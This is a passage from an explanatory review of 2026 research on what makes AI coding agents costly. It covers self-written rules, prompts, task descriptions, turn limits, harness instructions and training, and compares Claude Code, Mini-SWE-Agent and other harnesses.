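| Hypothesis before reading | Say what it expects to find before it opens a file | Restraint |
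| Reuse context | Check whether the code is already in its record | Restraint |
| Targeted patches | Replace the affected lines instead of rewriting the file | Method |
| Understand the test set-up | Look up the project's test runner | Method |
| Capture test output | Save the full output, and rerun only after a code change | Both |
| Keep scripts | Revise one script instead of writing new versions | Both |
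| Break loops | Try something different, or submit the best patch so far | Both |

This weakens the inference from the 41.73% saving. An agent that learns to save its test output no longer has to rerun tests to see a missing line. Its bill falls because its technique is better, even if it gives cost no more weight than before.

However, the model could already describe much of this technique with some help. Hu and colleagues also told each model which steps in its own runs their detectors had flagged, then had it study those runs and write rules for itself. Each agent ended up with between 23 and 41 rules. The rules for Claude Code included running each test command "once per code state" and saving the full output before searching it.

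These rules clearly lowered costs in only three of the eight settings, by 8.86% to 22.32%. Hu and colleagues suggest the rules were too specific. Some covered details, such as unusual characters in shell commands, that rarely matter in another project.

Writing the rules was also expensive. For Sonnet 4.6 in Mini-SWE-Agent, it cost $37.59, or 23% of the cost of solving the 300 tasks the model learned from. When the cost of writing the rules is spread over the 300 test tasks, a clear saving remains in only one setting, and Qwen becomes clearly more expensive on both benchmarks. Spread over 3,000 tasks, it would add less than 2% to the original cost.

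Repeated tests are a better check on restraint, because both sets of rules tell the agent not to rerun tests on unchanged code.

| Agent and rules | Repeated tests, Verified | Repeated tests, Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6, developers' principles | −39% | −23% |
| Claude Code, developers' principles | −5% | +46% |
| Claude Code, its own rules | +13% | +25% |

With the rules, Sonnet reran fewer tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, but in Claude Code it reran about as many or more. The counts are small and noisy. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the 46% increase is from about 0.5 to 0.7 reruns per task. Even so, Claude Code didn't rerun tests only because nobody asked it not to. Some reruns probably happened because it didn't know the right test command, as in the Django run.

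Sepidband and colleagues taught the agent a method more directly. With FlowPlan's mapping tools, the agent plans a change, makes it and checks the result against the plan. On SWE-bench Pro, Haiku 4.5 used a little under half as many tokens with FlowPlan as without it, and the newer Sonnet 5 used about three-quarters as many. Neither model's success rate changed significantly. Without FlowPlan, Haiku used about two-thirds of its tokens to reread code, inspect changes and test after its first substantive edit. Much of the saving came from giving the agent a clear way to tell that it had finished.

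### Short requests to save

Weinberger and Hozez tested a much shorter instruction on six large open models, using 24 small coding tasks. The instruction began "Work efficiently" and told the agent to start with the failing test, make the smallest sufficient change and stop once the task was complete.

The instruction did no measurable harm on clearly described tasks, but it saved little. It reduced reasoning for one model and did not change how the agents used their tools. This is weak evidence that nothing was left to save, because the ordinary prompt already named the file to change, gave the test command, and ended with "Stop when the tests pass."

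Prompts that asked for more work had much larger effects. Asking for several approaches multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, and asking for very deep thought multiplied them by 1.6 to 2.2. Neither increased success proportionately. Repeating the task in different words had almost no effect on cost, so the increase came from the requests rather than the longer prompts.

Asking an agent to be efficient can also make it stop too soon. On one task with an ambiguous description, three of five runs with this request failed the hidden tests, while all five without it passed. In the failed runs, the agent had not opened the repository file that contained the missing requirements. Five runs per group is a very small sample, but the cause is visible in the logs.

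Some apparent savings shrink when researchers repeat the experiment. In a pilot for *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, researchers told the agent to write at most two short sentences of reasoning before each command, and costs fell by 13% to 23%. In a larger test on 115 new tasks, with the success criteria fixed in advance, costs fell by only 3.9%. The success rate and the number of steps barely changed.

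The number of turns an agent takes affects cost more than the length of the text in each turn. In *TurnCost* (2026), which analysed coding agents in two harnesses, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, and the size of tool outputs for 4%. Asking an agent to write less can therefore save little if it still takes the same turns. *TurnCost* does not establish whether agents can take fewer turns without solving fewer tasks, but the results with Sonnet in Mini-SWE-Agent suggest that they sometimes can.

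### A fuller task description

Telling the agent more about the task can also lower the bill, even when the prompt doesn't mention cost or efficiency. For *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) wrote 12 descriptions of each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model Kimi K3 attempted every version in Mini-SWE-Agent 15 times at each of three reasoning settings, for 2,700 runs in total. The table shows what happened when Smékal removed parts of the full description, with 90% intervals.

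| Part removed | Change in cost | Change in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except a short user story | +29.7% (+5.1 to +58.7) | +16.4% (+4.9 to +30.7) |
| Concrete examples of correct behaviour | +11.6% (−5.3 to +32.3) | +7.0% (+1.6 to +14.1) |
| General criteria for success | −5.4% (−12.7 to +2.4) | −1.6% (−5.6 to +2.4) |

None of these cuts clearly changed the success rate. For the bare user story, the increase in cost ranged from 13% to 115% across tasks, and a stricter 95% interval for the average increase includes zero. These results come from five tasks and one model, which is a narrow basis for a general figure.

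Runs with the full description cost about 23% less than runs with the user story alone. That is more than Claude Code saved with the seven principles, though the models and harnesses differ. Better information alone can therefore produce a saving of this size. To isolate the effect of thrift, a tester has to compare prompts that contain the same facts about the task.

The description mattered less when the model reasoned more. Removing the concrete examples increased the number of turns by 20.1% at the low reasoning setting, but by only 2.1% at the maximum setting. Testing a cost instruction at one reasoning setting may therefore give a poor estimate of its effect at another.

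### Limits and outside controllers

A program outside the agent can also reduce costs by limiting how long the agent works. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) studies limits on the number of turns and proposes two, a fixed limit and a flexible one that gives the agent extra turns if it needs them.

*Done, But Still Working* estimates the effect of the fixed limit from recorded runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B. The limit was the number of turns that a quarter of unrestricted runs would exceed.

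| Stopping rule | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| End the run at the limit without a patch | 13–21% | −8 to −16 points |
| Submit the current patch at the limit | 13–21% | Up to −4.3 points |
| Stop at the first passing test result | 26–31% | Within 3 points |

The fixed limit did worse because it applied whether or not the patch already worked. Stopping at the first pass was less reliable on new tasks, where success fell by 3.9 points. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues used a lower, flexible turn limit, set at the 25th percentile of earlier runs and extended once, to the 50th. This limit cut costs by 41% and success by 10.7 points in their comparison with EET.

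A fixed limit shows nothing about an agent's habits, because the agent doesn't choose to stop. A flexible limit is harder to interpret, because it sends the agent a message when it grants more turns, and the agent may change how it works in response.

TokenEconomizer, the controller by Li and colleagues, also saves money from outside the agent. Across five combinations of agent and model, it cut the average cost by 18.4% to 30.9%, even after counting its own cost. The success rate rose in four combinations and fell by one point in the fifth, Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

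In Claude Code, the largest saving came from removing tools the agent was unlikely to use. The prompt described 23 tools on every turn, but in a sample of 60 tasks, the agent never called 16 of them. Removing unneeded descriptions alone cut costs by 13.2% with Sonnet 5 and 17.7% with Opus 4.8. The harness had put those descriptions in the prompt, so the agent did not cause that expense.

The controller also adds one-line facts from earlier tasks in the same repository, such as how to run its tests. This alone cut costs by 11.8% and 14.3%. An agent with no memory of earlier tasks has to look up the same facts again. Five of the six repositories cost more under the controller at first, but all six cost less by the sixth task. These savings show how much an agent's surroundings add to the cost, but they don't show that the agent was careless with the information it had.

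### Instructions already in the harness

Even if the user says nothing about cost, the harness may already include instructions on how the model should behave. Claude Code's built-in instructions include "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." Hu and colleagues found that near-copies of earlier scripts in Claude Code were mostly short throwaway commands, whereas agents in Mini-SWE-Agent, which has no such rule, also kept creating new files. With the same model, scripts similar to earlier ones were about six times as common in Mini-SWE-Agent as in Claude Code.

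Claude Code's restraint about creating files is therefore partly due to the harness. The rule may not be meant to save money, since unneeded files also clutter a repository. It can also raise costs, because the agent has to rewrite a throwaway script if it needs it again.

Harnesses differ greatly in how much instruction they give the model. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of system prompts, measured Claude Code's at about 78,000 characters, Gemini CLI's at 27,000 and Codex's at 22,000. Mini-SWE-Agent's prompt is the shortest of the four and introduces the model simply as "a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer", according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). Its results are therefore probably closer to a model's own habits, although its limited tools cause some repetition.

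Some set-ups show agents what they are spending. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which programs written by agents compete, the harness adds a line to every command output with the steps taken, the dollars spent and the limits on both. Low spending there would therefore not be evidence that agents save money unprompted.

Other instructions encourage agents to use more compute. The prompt for Ark, a prototype described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), tells the model to run tests when the task is to validate or fix behaviour. The harness may also affect how often agents run tests. Weinberger and Hozez ran the same models on the same tasks in Claude Code and in Pi, a smaller harness. About half of all tool calls in Claude Code ran tests, compared with 22% in Pi.

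Default reasoning settings also affect cost. DeepSeek Harness, another program for running agents, used intensive reasoning on every request in the version that Weinberger and Hozez tested. When their controller lowered the effort, the cost of Sonnet 5 fell by about 75%, and all 15 runs still succeeded. In Claude Code, the same adjustment saved about 19%. These tasks were easy, and the comparison by Li and colleagues showed that lower effort also reduced success on harder ones. If the user or the harness sets the effort unnecessarily high, that is not the model's decision.

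A tester can check part of this influence by using a custom output style in Claude Code for the with-and-without comparison suggested earlier. A custom style leaves out the built-in software-engineering instructions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The harness's tools would remain, so the test wouldn't reveal everything the harness contributes.

### Why agents waste money unprompted

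Poor tool feedback is the cause of waste with the most direct evidence. Agents in Mini-SWE-Agent reread code after edits that gave no confirmation, and they often read a whole file and then reread parts of it to find line numbers. In one run, Qwen-3.5 Plus printed a 2,243-line file and later reread three sections of 47 to 79 lines. Hu and colleagues counted between 255 and 897 rereads within an unbroken series of reads for each model in Mini-SWE-Agent. They counted 171 in Claude Code, whose reading tool shows line numbers. But better feedback doesn't remove all waste, since Sonnet reran unchanged tests about as often in Claude Code as in Mini-SWE-Agent.

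Another explanation is that agents can't see how much of their budget they have used. For *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), researchers added a running count of commands to each output in Mini-SWE-Agent. Without it, agents tended to use up their whole budget exploring and submit nothing. This observation comes from setting up the experiment, not from a controlled comparison, but it suggests that some agents explore less when they can see how much of their budget is left.

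The evidence from *CodeClash* is less encouraging. Its agents saw their costs and step count, but some models still often used all 30 steps, though they almost never reached the $1 spending limit. Using every step may be sensible in a competition, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the count. Not seeing prices can't explain why an agent reruns a test when it already has the result.

Training may also reward success without penalising extra compute. If a model receives the same reward for a correct patch after 20 steps as after 60, the reward does little to teach it the shorter route. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) supports the idea that training shapes how economically a model works. It compares HERO, a training method designed to save tokens as well as solve tasks, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Models trained with HERO solved more tasks than those trained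 with GRPO and used fewer tokens in both successful and failed attempts.

The result is also evidence against the claim that training always ignores cost, because some developers now train for token efficiency. It doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic train their models. Bai and colleagues found consistent differences between models in the same harness, and differences in training are one possible cause.

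The explanation with the least direct evidence is that companies that sell tokens profit from waste. A needless step brings the seller revenue under metered billing. But under a fixed-fee subscription, the seller pays for extra tokens up to the usage limit, so it has a reason to make its agent more economical. Hu and colleagues cite reports that subscribers could use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time on a monthly plan, that OpenAI was losing money on subscriptions, and that Anthropic had limited the use of Claude Code.

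Comparing harnesses doesn't show whether a company has a commercial motive for making its agent wasteful. With the same model, Anthropic's Claude Code had a smaller share of flagged waste than Mini-SWE-Agent, an open-source program. But in experiments by Weinberger and Hozez, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as Pi. Much of that comparison used open models that Anthropic doesn't sell, and Anthropic may have chosen a long prompt and frequent tests to make the agent reliable. Showing a commercial motive would require evidence of why the company made those choices, such as internal records or changes to the agent that follow changes in billing.
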